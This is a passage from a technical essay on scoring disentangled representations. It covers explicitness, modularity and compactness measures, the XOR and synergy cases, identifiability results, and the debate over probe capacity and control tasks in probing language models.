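| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
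| Loss falls in a straight line | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

InfoE is the safer single number because it is high only when a linear probe predicts the factors. But it gives the first two codes the same score, even though a slightly larger probe would recover most of the factor from one and nothing more from the other. It also can't distinguish a constant code from one whose information is complete but hard to extract. A researcher who wants to know whether to improve the encoder or use a larger probe needs both I and E.

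InfoE can also be misleading for large codes, because the paper fits the probe without regularisation and computes InfoE on the same images. This matters little for the paper's own models, which have twice as many code dimensions as factors and 10,000 evaluation images. But a linear probe on 12,288 pixels would have more weights than there are images, and could fit almost any labels perfectly.

### Results on the robotic-arm photographs

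Eastwood and colleagues published their results in October 2022 and revised the paper in February 2023. They used the MPI3D photographs and Cars3D. Some of the codes they scored were artificial, made from the true factor values, which is a good way to check that a measure behaves sensibly.

The code made by adding noise to the true factor values had an explicitness close to 1. Although the noise removed some information, what remained was still in the simplest possible form, so using a larger probe barely improved the predictions.

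Another artificial code mixes the labels linearly, so that each dimension is a weighted sum of the true factor values. Its explicitness was 1.0 with neural-network probes, because even the simplest network in the series can undo the mixing with suitable weighted sums. With random forests, its explicitness fell to 0.72. A decision tree splits the data on one dimension at a time, so its boundaries run parallel to the axes. After mixing, the boundary between small and large values of a factor is diagonal, and a tree has to approximate it with a staircase. A finer staircase requires more splits, so shallow trees do badly and the loss keeps falling as the trees get deeper.

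Among the codes from real images, raw pixels had an explicitness of 0.82 with neural-network probes, compared with 0.71 for the VAE. This seems to count against the measure, since supporters of explicitness often use raw pixels as their example of a code that is complete but hard to read. The capacity scale partly explains the result. If capacity means extra parameters beyond a linear probe, every linear probe has a capacity of zero, whether it has 12,288 weights for each output or, on a ten-dimensional code, only ten.

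The other part is geometric. Imagine a picture with eight columns and one bright dot. A compact code might store the dot's column as a number from 1 to 8. A probe on that code needs both a lower and an upper limit to tell whether the dot is in one of the four middle columns, and a single linear threshold can't provide both. A probe on the pixels only needs to add the brightness of those four columns. Many questions about position become weighted sums in this way because each position has its own dimension in the picture. MPI3D is close to this situation because it shows a single arm in a controlled scene. A VAE has to compress the same information into a few numbers, and its reconstruction network can decode a curved arrangement that a linear probe can't.

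So the result means only that a more complicated probe brings relatively little further benefit once a user has accepted an input with thousands of dimensions. It doesn't mean that pixels are easier to use overall. DiCarlo and Cox's natural-image example is less favourable to pixels. They rendered two faces as 14,400-pixel images with mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting, and describe the resulting surfaces as "hopelessly tangled".

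### Larger codes are easier to read

Eastwood and colleagues included a separate size score, S, to show this drawback and put the other scores in context. S is the number of factors divided by the number of code dimensions. With the seven factors of MPI3D, a ten-dimensional code has an S of 0.7, a hundred-dimensional code has 0.07, and 12,288 pixel values have about 0.0006. Calculating S requires no probe, and S does not measure whether the dimensions contain anything useful.

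Their series of autoencoders shows why that context matters. Explicitness barely changed between five and ten dimensions, but it rose with much larger codes. Ten dimensions already captured almost all the information, so the extra dimensions helped mostly by changing how the code arranged it. A larger code can store a factor in several forms at once, for example as an angle, its sine and its cosine, and a linear probe can use whichever form suits the prediction task.

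DiCarlo and Cox suggest that the brain uses the same effect. V1 has about 100 times as many neurons as the retina has output cells, and they argue that spreading the signals over more dimensions makes it easier to find flat boundaries between objects. On this view, the encoder uses more numbers so that later stages can use simpler computations. Someone with millions of labelled examples can fit the thousands of weights that a large code requires, while someone with fifty examples may prefer ten dimensions and a slightly nonlinear readout.

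Comparing the explicitness of codes of very different sizes is therefore unfair unless one reports the sizes. The comparison between V1 and the inferotemporal cortex avoided this problem because both populations had the same number of neurons.

### Easy for which reader?

The most serious objection to explicitness is that how easy a code is to read depends on the method used to read it. Ridgeway and Mozer recognized this in 2018. They describe an implicit "hierarchy of simplicity" in the literature, in which a threshold on one dimension is simpler than a threshold on a weighted sum of all dimensions, which is simpler than a combination of several such thresholds. But this hierarchy depends on which operations are treated as basic. For example, linearly mixed labels are easy for a linear probe to recover but hard for a decision tree.

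The choice of probe can reverse comparisons between trained encoders. In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, linear probes on 3D Shapes gave an InfoE of 0.98 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.82 for the β-TCVAE, a variant of the VAE that penalises statistical dependence between code dimensions. With random forests, the autoencoder's informativeness was 0.82 and the β-TCVAE's was 0.99. The two measures are on different scales, so their values can't be compared directly, but the order of the models changed. The autoencoder probably mixed the factors in a nearly linear way, while the β-TCVAE aligned them better with single dimensions but encoded some of them nonlinearly. Over all the models and datasets, the two measures still agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

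E also depends on the scale chosen for capacity. Suppose one code has losses of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and another has 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. If the four probes are one unit of capacity apart, E is 0.83 for the first code and 0.80 for the second. If the step from the linear probe to the smallest nonlinear one counts as three units and the other steps still count as one, the scores become 0.70 and 0.72, so the order reverses even though the codes and probes are the same. Adding larger probes at the end can also raise E. If the worked example continued to capacity 10 with the loss still at 0.1, its score would go from 0.77 to 0.93, because the triangle would grow while the area stayed the same.

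Eastwood and colleagues respond by defining E for a given code, factor and probe family. They report separate results for neural networks and random forests instead of looking for one correct probe. Ridgeway and Mozer argue that whether a code is explicit depends on what the next stage does with it. In deep learning, the next stage usually starts by computing weighted sums, so they consider linear separability a natural test for factors with discrete values.

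Both answers are good enough for practical use. If an engineer plans to put a linear layer or a random forest on top of a frozen encoder, the matching probe measures how well that will work. But neither answer supports calling one code more explicit than another without naming a reader. For E, one should also state the capacities, use the same ones for every code, and be suspicious of small differences.

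### Later use

The five DCI-ES scores joined the standard lists of metrics fairly quickly. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey, describes E as measuring a representation's ease of use. Other papers use InfoE, including *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024). Some researchers measure explicitness under another name. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), a thesis, computes informativeness with linear regression instead of the lasso and random forests of the 2018 framework. Its score therefore measures linear decodability, which is close to what DiCarlo and Cox mean by untangling.

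Mueller and colleagues applied E to language models, comparing the models' raw activations with the features of sparse autoencoders, which re-encode an activation vector as a longer one in which most entries are zero. All the sparse autoencoders they tested had high informativeness and explicitness scores, and they take this to mean that probes of limited capacity can recover all four sentence labels almost perfectly. They did not find the same pattern for the raw activations. The features are computed from the activations and can't contain extra information about the sentences, so the improvement must be in the format. It is hard to tell how much of it comes from sparsity and how much from the longer vector, because they left out the size score. They also used linear probes to measure informativeness, so their I partly measures explicitness.

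Most recent work on large models doesn't draw the whole curve. It compares a linear probe with a small neural network, which amounts to a curve with two points. If the loss is 1 − R² and the baseline is 1, the formula for E then reduces to

E = 1 − (R² of the neural network − R² of the linear probe)

provided that the neural network does at least as well. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports such a pair for a world model, a network that learns to predict how its environment will change. A linear probe recovered an agent's position from the model's code with an R² of 0.9977, and a neural network with two layers reached 0.9994, so the two-point E is 0.998. A second trained version of the model had an R² of 0.9971 with the linear probe but the same 0.9994 with the neural network. The tiny difference between the two versions was therefore in how easily a probe could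 read the position, and the paper concludes that missing information could not explain the training failures it was investigating.

A small gap between linear and nonlinear probes is less informative when the probes have little training data. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) trained linear and two-layer probes to detect misconceptions from the activations of frozen language models. It scored them by macro-F1, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms in each category and averages over the categories. The two-layer probe did worse than the linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons on a dataset with 565 examples, but better in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032, on one with 15,384 examples. These gains are small compared with scores that reached 0.73 to 0.79 for one of the models, where chance was 0.04, so the paper reasonably describes the information as largely accessible to a linear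 probe. But the two-layer probe's poor results on the smaller dataset, taken alone, could just as well reflect overfitting, and the paper acknowledges that a larger probe or more data might still reveal nonlinear structure.

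## Modularity: are the factors kept apart?

An encoder might turn the picture of the red cube into three numbers, each a different weighted sum of colour, shape and angle. A linear probe can undo the mixing and recover every factor, so the code is informative and explicit. But repainting the cube changes all three numbers, and no single number represents one factor. In a modular code, repainting the cube would change only the dimensions for colour. People who consider modularity essential therefore see the mixing as a fault.

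With a modular code, someone who only needs the shape can keep the shape dimensions and discard the rest, and a change of colour can't affect a program that receives only those dimensions. Eastwood and Williams expect a code that is both modular and informative to meet two other popular requirements as well. If an object moves, the dimensions for its position change accordingly (equivariance), while those for its class and texture stay the same (invariance).

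One can make an explicit code modular by training a linear probe for each factor and using the list of the probes' outputs as the new code, but this takes images with known factor values. Eastwood and Williams point out that one could use the true factors to find the rotation that best aligns a code with them. They don't do this because they want to evaluate models that won't have the true factors when in use. Carbonneau and colleagues would instead prefer a score computed after finding the right axes. In their thought experiment, rotating a perfectly separated code leaves the factors as independent as before, yet lowers the existing modularity and compactness scores.

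The disagreement is largely about whether the user has labels. With enough labelled images to fit a rotation, a user loses little by starting from a rotated code. Without labels, a user can still vary one dimension of a modular code at a time and see what changes in the reconstructed image, but doing so in a rotated code changes several factors at once.

### Scoring the separation

Both groups that proposed the criteria in 2018 start from a matrix with one row for each code dimension and one column for each factor. Locatello and colleagues describe several other scores that also reduce such a matrix to a single number, usually by comparing the largest entries within each row or column. Comparisons within a row test modularity by showing whether a dimension encodes several factors, and comparisons within a column test compactness by showing whether a factor is spread across several dimensions.

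Ridgeway and Mozer fill the matrix with mutual information. Let m_ij be the number of bits that dimension c_i has about factor z_j, let m_i,max be the largest entry in row i, and let K be the number of factors. The score for the dimension is

modularity_i = 1 − Σ_j m_ij² / [ (K − 1) × m_i,max² ]

where the sum leaves out the factor with the largest entry. A dimension with information about only one factor scores 1, and a dimension with equal information about all of them scores 0. The score for the whole code is the plain average over dimensions. As Ridgeway and Mozer note, this average doesn't show whether the code covers every factor, so they report explicitness alongside it.

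Eastwood and Williams fill the matrix with importances instead. R_ij measures how much a trained probe relies on dimension c_i to predict factor z_j. For the lasso, a linear probe with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero, it is the size of the weight. For a random forest, it reflects how often the trees split on that dimension. After scaling each column to add up to 1, Eastwood and colleagues compute D and C from entropies:

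D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij, where P_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_ik

C_j = 1 + Σ_i R_ij log_L R_ij

Here L is the number of code dimensions, and 0 × log 0 is taken to be 0. C is the average of the C_j. D is the average of the D_i weighted by ρ_i = (1/K) Σ_j R_ij, so dimensions that the probes barely use have little effect on D.

The same small matrix can illustrate both methods if its entries stand for bits in one case and importances in the other.

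| | Shape | Colour | Modularity_i | D_i | Weight ρ_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Dimension 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Dimension 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

Ridgeway and Mozer's score is the average of 0.89, 0 and 1, or 0.63. D is 0.6 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.41. The shape column scores 0.70 because one dimension accounts for most of its total, and the colour column scores 0.18 because all three dimensions contribute. C is the average of these two scores, or 0.44.

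Dimension 1 accounts for most of the gap between 0.63 and 0.41. It is three times as strongly related to shape as to colour. Ridgeway and Mozer's measure squares this ratio to nine to one, which gives a high score, while D uses the entropy of the 75–25 split, which is 0.81 of its maximum and gives a low score. Dimension 2 narrows the gap. It contains almost no information about the factors, yet it makes up a third of Ridgeway and Mozer's average and only a tenth of D.

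This lack of weighting matters in practice because experimenters rarely measure every factor. Carbonneau and colleagues took a perfect code for eight factors and computed its scores as if they knew only some of the factors. D remained reliable, but Ridgeway and Mozer's score did not, because it also averages over the dimensions for unmeasured factors.

A drawback of D is that it depends on the probe. In the teapot experiment, the VAE's code had a D of 0.67 with the lasso and 0.86 with random forests, and InfoGAN's had 0.75 and 0.91. Neural networks have no built-in measure of how important each dimension is, so Eastwood and colleagues use SAGE, which estimates how much each dimension contributes on average to the probe's performance.

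Their linearly mixed labels for the MPI3D photographs are a larger version of the mixed-up cube, with a nearly equal share of all seven factors in every code dimension. With neural-network probes, this code scored a perfect 1.0 for informativeness and explicitness, but only 0.13 for D and 0.22 for C. The theoretical values of D and C are 0. The measured values were probably higher because the probe has to use small random differences between the dimensions, and it need not rely on all of them equally. Without those differences, the dimensions would be identical and the factors unrecoverable.

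Modularity and explicitness also vary separately in trained encoders. On the same photographs, D was 0.15 for the VAE and 0.46 for the β-VAE, while explicitness was nearly the same, at 0.71 and 0.74. Informativeness was slightly lower for the β-VAE (0.96, compared with 0.99), so lost information may also explain part of the fall in explicitness that Ridgeway and Mozer saw at higher β, although their images and scores were different.

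### Six toy codes

The table rates six simple codes for two factors. In the first five, the factors a and b are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the last, the factors are a binary colour b and an angle θ that can take any value on the full circle. Here, "compact" has the strict meaning that exactly one dimension carries each factor.

| Code | Informative | Linearly explicit | Modular | Compact |
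|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: (a, b) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation by 45 degrees: (a − b, a + b)/√2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Constant: (0, 0) | No | No | Yes, trivially | Not applicable |
| Both factors in every dimension: (2a + b, 2a + b) | Yes | Only a | No | No |
| XOR: (a, a XOR b) | Yes | Only a | Depends on the definition | No |
| Sine and cosine: (sin θ, cos θ, b) | Yes | Depends on the question | Yes | No |

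In the code with both factors in every dimension, each dimension holds the number 2a + b, which runs from 0 to 3. A threshold between 1 and 2 recovers a. No single threshold recovers b, because b alternates between 0 and 1 as the number increases, and the second dimension doesn't help because it is a copy of the first.

How well a linear probe recovers an angle from its sine and cosine depends on what the probe has to predict. If it has to predict the number of degrees, the best linear probe has an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61, because that number jumps from 359 to 0 at a point where the sine and cosine hardly change. If it only has to pick out one of ten evenly spaced directions, it can do so perfectly, because a straight line can separate any one of ten points on a circle from the other nine. Carbonneau and colleagues measured both on a code for four angles and got 0.6 from the lasso and 1.0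 from Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness score.

Ridgeway and Mozer drew up a similar table of sixteen small codes, half of them deliberately noisy. Only one of the sixteen was modular, compact and explicit.

### Information that only appears in combination

The XOR code shows that "carries information about a factor" is ambiguous, because a dimension can be uninformative alone but informative in combination with another. The value of a XOR b is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they are the same. Knowing only that it is 1 reveals nothing about a, because a = 1, b = 0 and a = 0, b = 1 are equally likely. Each of the four combinations of a and a XOR b has probability 1/4 = 1/2 × 1/2, so every logarithm in the formula for mutual information is log 1 = 0, and the mutual information is exactly 0 bits. The same holds for b. Yet both dimensions of the code together determine b, so they jointly contain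 the full bit. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) treats XOR as the standard example of such "synergistic" information.

In Ridgeway and Mozer's matrix, the row for a dimension that encodes a XOR b contains only zeros, so the dimension's modularity score is 1 − 0/0, which is undefined. Estimates from a finite sample are rarely exactly zero, so in practice the formula divides one sampling error by another. For two fair binary factors, the dimension then scores about 0.85 on average, and the whole code about 0.92. The software library Latte implements the score with a default mutual-information threshold of 10⁻¹². This can detect exact zeros but not typical sampling errors, which are closer to 10⁻⁴ bits with 10,000 images.

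A score of 0.92 is misleading, because the factors aren't kept apart in any useful sense. Changing a while b stays the same changes both dimensions. D is a better measure here if the probe is flexible enough. The probe needs both dimensions to predict b. If it relies on them equally, and predicts a from the first dimension alone, D is 0.31 and C is 0.5.

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, argue that almost all existing scores miss information spread over several dimensions. In the code (b, a, a XOR b), for example, the first dimension encodes b, but the last two together also determine it. The dimensions look ideal when examined one at a time, because a XOR b seems to contain nothing on its own. They propose a test modelled on gene knockout, in which geneticists disable a gene to see which function is lost. Mahon and colleagues remove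 the dimension assigned to a factor, train a neural network to predict the factor from the remaining dimensions, and subtract its accuracy from that of a network given the whole code. Both networks recover b perfectly in this example, so the knockout score is 0, which shows that b is also encoded outside its assigned dimension.

The knockout test alone would not detect that the two-dimensional code (a, a XOR b) mixes its factors. Removing the dimension assigned to b leaves only a, which carries no information about b, so accuracy in predicting b drops to chance and the code appears well separated. Mahon and colleagues therefore combine the test with a second score, the accuracy of predicting each factor from its own dimension alone, rescaled so that chance is 0. The second score for b is 0 because a XOR b alone predicts b no better than guessing. They report that encodings like XOR also occur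 in trained models.

*Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (2021) covers both cases with one scheme. It divides the information that one code dimension and the rest of the code jointly hold about a factor into four parts: what only the dimension has, what only the rest has, what both have (redundant), and what appears only when they are combined (synergistic). In a well-separated code, the dimension has as much unique information as possible and the other three parts are small. In the code (a, a XOR b), the whole bit of information about b is synergistic.

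### What separation and recovery guarantee together

Zhang and Sugiyama avoid the problem with XOR because their definition of modularity refers to changes instead of bits. They divide the code into parts, one for each factor, and each part may have several dimensions. The code is modular if part i is a function of factor i alone:

c_i = m_i(z_i) for every combination of factor values

They prove that this is equivalent to a test one could run with a renderer, varying the colour and angle in every possible way while keeping the shape fixed. The code passes if its shape part stays constant. The XOR code fails because a XOR b changes when a changes, even if b is fixed.

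Modularity alone admits the constant code. Their other requirement, exact recovery of the factors by some function h, admits a rotation, which h can simply reverse. Neither condition is enough, but Zhang and Sugiyama prove that a code meeting both has a reader that works part by part:

h(c) = (h_1(c_1), h_2(c_2), ..., h_K(c_K))

Colour can therefore be read from the colour part alone, shape from the shape part, and so on. To prove this for colour, suppose someone has only the colour part of the red cube's code. They can add the shape and angle parts from the code of a reference object, say a blue sphere at 0 degrees. Because the code is modular, the result is the code of a red sphere at 0 degrees. The function h recovers the factors of every possible object, so it returns "red" as the colour.

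The last step assumes that a red sphere can exist. Zhang and Sugiyama assume that every combination of factor values can occur and that the experimenter knows in advance which part of the code belongs to which factor. The theorem also depends on defining modularity in terms of changes. If modularity only required each dimension to have mutual information with at most one factor, the code (a, a XOR b) would count as modular and informative, but nobody could read b from the second dimension alone.

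Being able to read each factor from its own part is weaker than separation. If every part stores a copy of all the factors, colour can be read from the colour part and shape from the shape part, but no part is free of the other factors. The theorem also does not imply that the readers h_i are simple, because a part could store the angle in a scrambled form that only a large network can decode.

A code can also meet both conditions and still be awkward to edit. Suppose the colour part stores the colour twice. Every image gives two matching copies, so a code with two different copies corresponds to no image. Changing only one copy therefore produces a code that h is not guaranteed to read. For people who want to move freely through the code space, Zhang and Sugiyama suggest also requiring that every possible code be the code of some combination of factors.

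### From definitions to distances

Real encoders almost never meet such definitions exactly. In *Enriching Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama show how to turn a yes-or-no definition into a measure of how far an encoder is from satisfying it. They replace "equals" with a distance, "and" with a sum, "for all" with an aggregate such as the maximum or the mean, and "there exists" with the lowest value over all candidates. They prove that an encoder with a score of zero satisfies the original definition. The reverse also holds unless the definition contains an "if ... then". One of their two definitions of informativeness contains one, so its score can penalise an encoder that merely shrinks the factors.

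For modularity, the recipe gives the distance to the nearest modular encoder. Their example has two binary factors and two code dimensions:

| Factors | Code | Nearest modular code |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (2, 4) |
| (0, 1) | (3, 4) | (2, 6) |
| (1, 0) | (5, 6) | (6, 4) |
| (1, 1) | (7, 8) | (6, 6) |

The first dimension should depend only on the first factor, but it takes the values 1 and 3 when that factor is 0, and 5 and 7 when it is 1, so its variance is 1 in both cases. The second dimension takes the values 2 and 6 when the second factor is 0, and 4 and 8 when it is 1, so its variance is 4 in both cases. With squared distances, the total is 1 + 4 = 5, while a modular code would give 0. A worst-case measure can instead use the largest gap between values while the factor is fixed, which gives 2 + 4 = 6.

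These measures need no probe or bins, and because they are differentiable, an encoder can be trained directly to reduce them. But their values depend on the code's units. Dividing every number in the example by 100 would reduce the 5 to 0.0005 without separating the factors any further, so these measures should be paired with an informativeness score that is sensitive to scale.

Zhang and Sugiyama rescaled the measures so that 1 is perfect, then tested them on artificial codes. The constant code scored 1.00 on all five versions of modularity, as the definition implies. A rotation scored 1.00 on every version of informativeness, but its modularity was 0.80 when measured by variance and 0.05 when measured by largest gap. All the versions give perfect scores to the same codes, but an imperfect score means little unless the reader knows which version produced it.

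### When the code equals the factors

Researchers in independent component analysis, which tries to recover separate sources from mixed signals, have long wanted a stronger result than high scores. They want identifiability, a guarantee that the code equals the true factors apart from some harmless changes. Eastwood and colleagues proved that perfect scores imply such guarantees if the code has as many dimensions as there are factors, and the factors and dimensions are scaled to a variance of 1.

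| Scores equal to 1 | Conditions on the probe | The code equals the factors up to |
|---|---|---|
| D, C and I | Linear, with importances taken from the sizes of its weights | Order and sign |
| D, C and I | Invertible and differentiable, with an importance of zero exactly when the probe ignores a dimension | Order and an invertible rescaling of each factor, possibly nonlinear |
| I and E | The simplest probe in the series is linear | An invertible linear map |

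If D and C are both 1, all the entropies are zero, so each row and each column of the importance matrix has exactly one non-zero entry. The probe therefore predicts each factor from a single dimension that no other factor uses. If I is also 1 and the probe is linear, each factor equals its dimension multiplied by a constant. Both have a variance of 1, so the constant must be 1 or −1, which proves the first guarantee.

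The linearly mixed labels belong in the last row. I and E are 1, so the code is a reversible linear mixture of the factors, and the low D and C show that the factors are not separated. Eastwood and colleagues suggest diagnosing a code this way, using the lowest score to identify which kind of guarantee fails. For example, if D, C and I were all 1 and only E were lower, the factors would be separate but some would be stored on a nonlinear scale.

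The conditions are hard to meet. SAGE measures a dimension's average contribution, so a dimension that helps with some images and hurts with others can average out to zero even though the probe uses it. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE may therefore fail the condition in the second row, so even perfect scores from their own neural-network probes might not establish the guarantee. Random forests meet the condition on importances, but they aren't invertible. The theorems also cover only scores of exactly 1, so they don't establish how close to the factors a code with a D of 0.97 must be.

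### Does compactness belong in the definition?

The first two guarantees require C to be 1, which a code that stores an angle as a sine and a cosine can't achieve. Such angles are one of Ridgeway and Mozer's two reasons for leaving compactness out of the definition. The other is that if each factor has to fit into as few dimensions as possible, there are few acceptable solutions, and training can get stuck in a poor one. Allowing redundancy creates many equivalent solutions, which makes a good one easier to find. They grant that compactness makes a code easier to interpret. The argument from angles is more convincing because it would hold even if training always worked perfectly.

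In the 2018 teapot experiment, InfoGAN had the most compact code of the four models, with a compactness score (C) of 0.87 under random forests, but it still spread the teapot's horizontal angle over three of its ten dimensions. Several code dimensions in the experiment resembled the sine or cosine of that angle.

Carbonneau and colleagues add that compactness only makes sense for factors that are single quantities, and many factors of interest are not. A speaker's identity depends on pitch, speech rate and other properties of the voice that even experts can't fully list. A light source has a position in three dimensions, a direction, a colour, a shape, a size and an intensity. It would be a mistake to demand one dimension for "the speaker" or "the light", but it is reasonable to demand that the dimensions for the speaker contain no information about the words spoken.

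They also point out that if a code represents all the factors and has exactly as many dimensions as there are factors, perfect modularity forces perfect compactness, because each factor needs at least one dimension and none are left over. Compactness doesn't force modularity, because one dimension can hold two factors while another holds none. Mahon and colleagues give a similar example from a trained model, a β-TCVAE trained on 3D Shapes in which the same dimension had the most information about both size and colour.

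Zhang and Sugiyama trace part of the dispute to two meanings of "not compact": that a factor is recoverable from a part of the code that belongs to another factor, which they want to avoid, or that the factor's own part has several dimensions, which they consider more or less harmless. C is lower in both cases. Carbonneau and colleagues tested a code of four angles, each stored as a sine and a cosine, and measured a modularity of 1.0 and a compactness of 0.7 with random forests. The entropy formula gives about the same compactness, 1 − log₈ 2 = 0.67, for a factor spread evenly over two of eight dimensions. With 92 unused dimensions added, the same angles would score 1 − log₁₀₀ 2, or 0.85, so C is hard to compare between codes of different sizes.

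Other compactness scores are cruder. The mutual information gap, or MIG, subtracts the second-largest entry in a factor's column from the largest and divides by the factor's entropy. It gave 0 to codes with two copies of each factor and to codes with four. The lasso version of C gave both a perfect 1.0, because the lasso used only one copy of each factor.

Mahon and colleagues argue for the stricter definition, with one dimension per factor. They say the usual scores already assume it, as does the common practice of changing one dimension at a time to see how the image changes. If a factor may occupy any group of dimensions, finding the group could mean checking exponentially many subsets, and even then one might not know what a single dimension represents. The worry about subsets is justified for codes like XOR, but it is much weaker for a code that is modular in Zhang and Sugiyama's sense,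 where one can find a factor's dimensions by changing only that factor and checking each dimension separately for a change. The worry about meaning is harder to dismiss, because knowing that twelve dimensions jointly describe a speaker doesn't explain what the seventh one does.

*Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) argues that scores centred on modularity ignore explicitness and generally can't capture compactness, so they don't reliably reflect disentanglement. Do, Le and colleagues (2025) name explicitness and modularity as the two critical aspects and propose new scores for only those two. Their scores are based on Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. A low C is a useful warning that the code is redundant or mixed when the factor is a single number on a straight scale, such as an object's size.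 For angles, voices and lighting, it may only mean that the encoder used as many dimensions as the factor needs.

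## Does the probe find the factor or learn to compute it?

Nearly all the scores so far depend on a trained probe, so a good score may be partly due to the probe rather than the representation. Suppose a large neural network, trained on 300,000 labelled images, predicts the cube's angle almost perfectly from raw pixels. It can do this because it has learned to compute the angle itself. If the same network does equally well on a ten-dimensional code, we can't tell from the score whether the encoder or the network did most of the computation.

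Researchers who probe language models argued about this question in a few papers from 2019 and 2020. The models they studied are long out of date, but people still use the papers' methods.

### Random labels for words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed testing each probe on a second task that the encoder can't have learned. The paper's main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe receives the vector for one word in a sentence and outputs one of 45 tags, such as "adjective" or "singular noun". The vectors came from ELMo, a 2018 language model whose vector for a word depends on the rest of the sentence.

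For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "dog" draws the tag for adverbs, it counts as an adverb in every sentence, in training and test data alike. No rule of grammar connects words with these tags, so a probe has to work out which word it has been given and memorise the tag. The best possible accuracy is therefore the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus some lucky guesses on the rest. The score is

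selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A second pair of tasks used sentence structure. The real task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, as "dog" depends on "barks" in "the dog barks". In the control task, each vocabulary word was randomly assigned one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word.

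| Task and probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

A bilinear probe is the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words. In tagging, the large network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels and 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang concluded that its small advantage on the real task may come from its extra capacity, and that its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real labels but made memorising harder. Penalising large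 weights also helped, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, mostly did not.

Even with settings chosen for selectivity, a network with two hidden layers scored 92.8% on the dependency task, against 91.0% for the bilinear probe. They took this to mean that ELMo contains some syntactic information that a bilinear probe cannot extract, so they did not conclude that everyone should use linear probes. More broadly, they argued that a probe's results depend on its own capacity as well as on the representation, just as a craftsperson's results depend on both skill and materials.

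Selectivity also complicated a comparison of ELMo's layers. A linear tagger was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Most words have a usual tag, so a probe that can identify a word can often predict its tag. Words are easier to identify from the first layer, which may explain the tagger's higher accuracy there.

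### What selectivity measures

Pimentel and colleagues, who recommend using the best-performing probe regardless of its size, agree that probing needs baselines but object to the control task. They point out that the ideal solver for this task is a lookup table with no trained parameters, which returns a word's tag from the training data and assigns the most common tag to new words. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. The control task also removes ambiguity, because it gives each word a single random tag, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb in English.

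The two groups even disagreed about how to interpret the same kind of tagging error, which can't settle the question on its own. The larger network often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural, and the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the network had combined separate signs of "plural" and "name" by itself, so its tags misrepresented what ELMo encodes. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the network makes fewer errors overall, so a weaker probe gives more chances to misread the representation.

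A more serious difficulty is that the code contains information about the random tags, because a vector that identifies its word also determines the word's tag, even a random one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that extracts a property by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier on its vectors. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. That small gap would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other test ranked it as the most selective. The paper therefore questioned the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Low selectivity can mean that the probe memorises easily, that the code makes words easy to identify, or both.

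Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between the code's contribution and the probe's. As described earlier, they split a probe's cross-entropy into the uncertainty that the code leaves and the extra loss from the probe's imperfect probabilities. A low loss can come from the first part, which depends on the code, or from the second, which depends on the probe. This doesn't contradict the argument of Pimentel and colleagues that a good score on new data must draw on information in the code, but the probe may have supplied the computation. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since one asked what the code contains and the other asked how much was left for the probe to do.

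Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the control task with an alternative proposed by Pimentel and colleagues, which keeps the real labels and degrades the code, for example by replacing each BERT vector with one that ignores the sentence. In theory, the errors of the two methods differ only by a constant. In an experiment with over 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. These correlations are weak by ordinary standards, and someone choosing a probe could easily get a different answer from each control. Zhu and Rudzicz call the agreement high because accuracy and cross-entropy correlate no better with each other.

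### Description length

Three proposals from 2020 directly measure how hard it is for a probe to learn the factor. An invented example illustrates all three. Each image shows one of four equally common shapes, and two codes represent the images. The noisy code makes shape easy to read but loses some information about it. The tangled code keeps all of that information, but a probe needs more data to learn to read it. The table gives a probe's average loss on new images, in bits.

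| Labelled images used for training | Noisy code | Tangled code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 or more | 0.4 | 0.05 |

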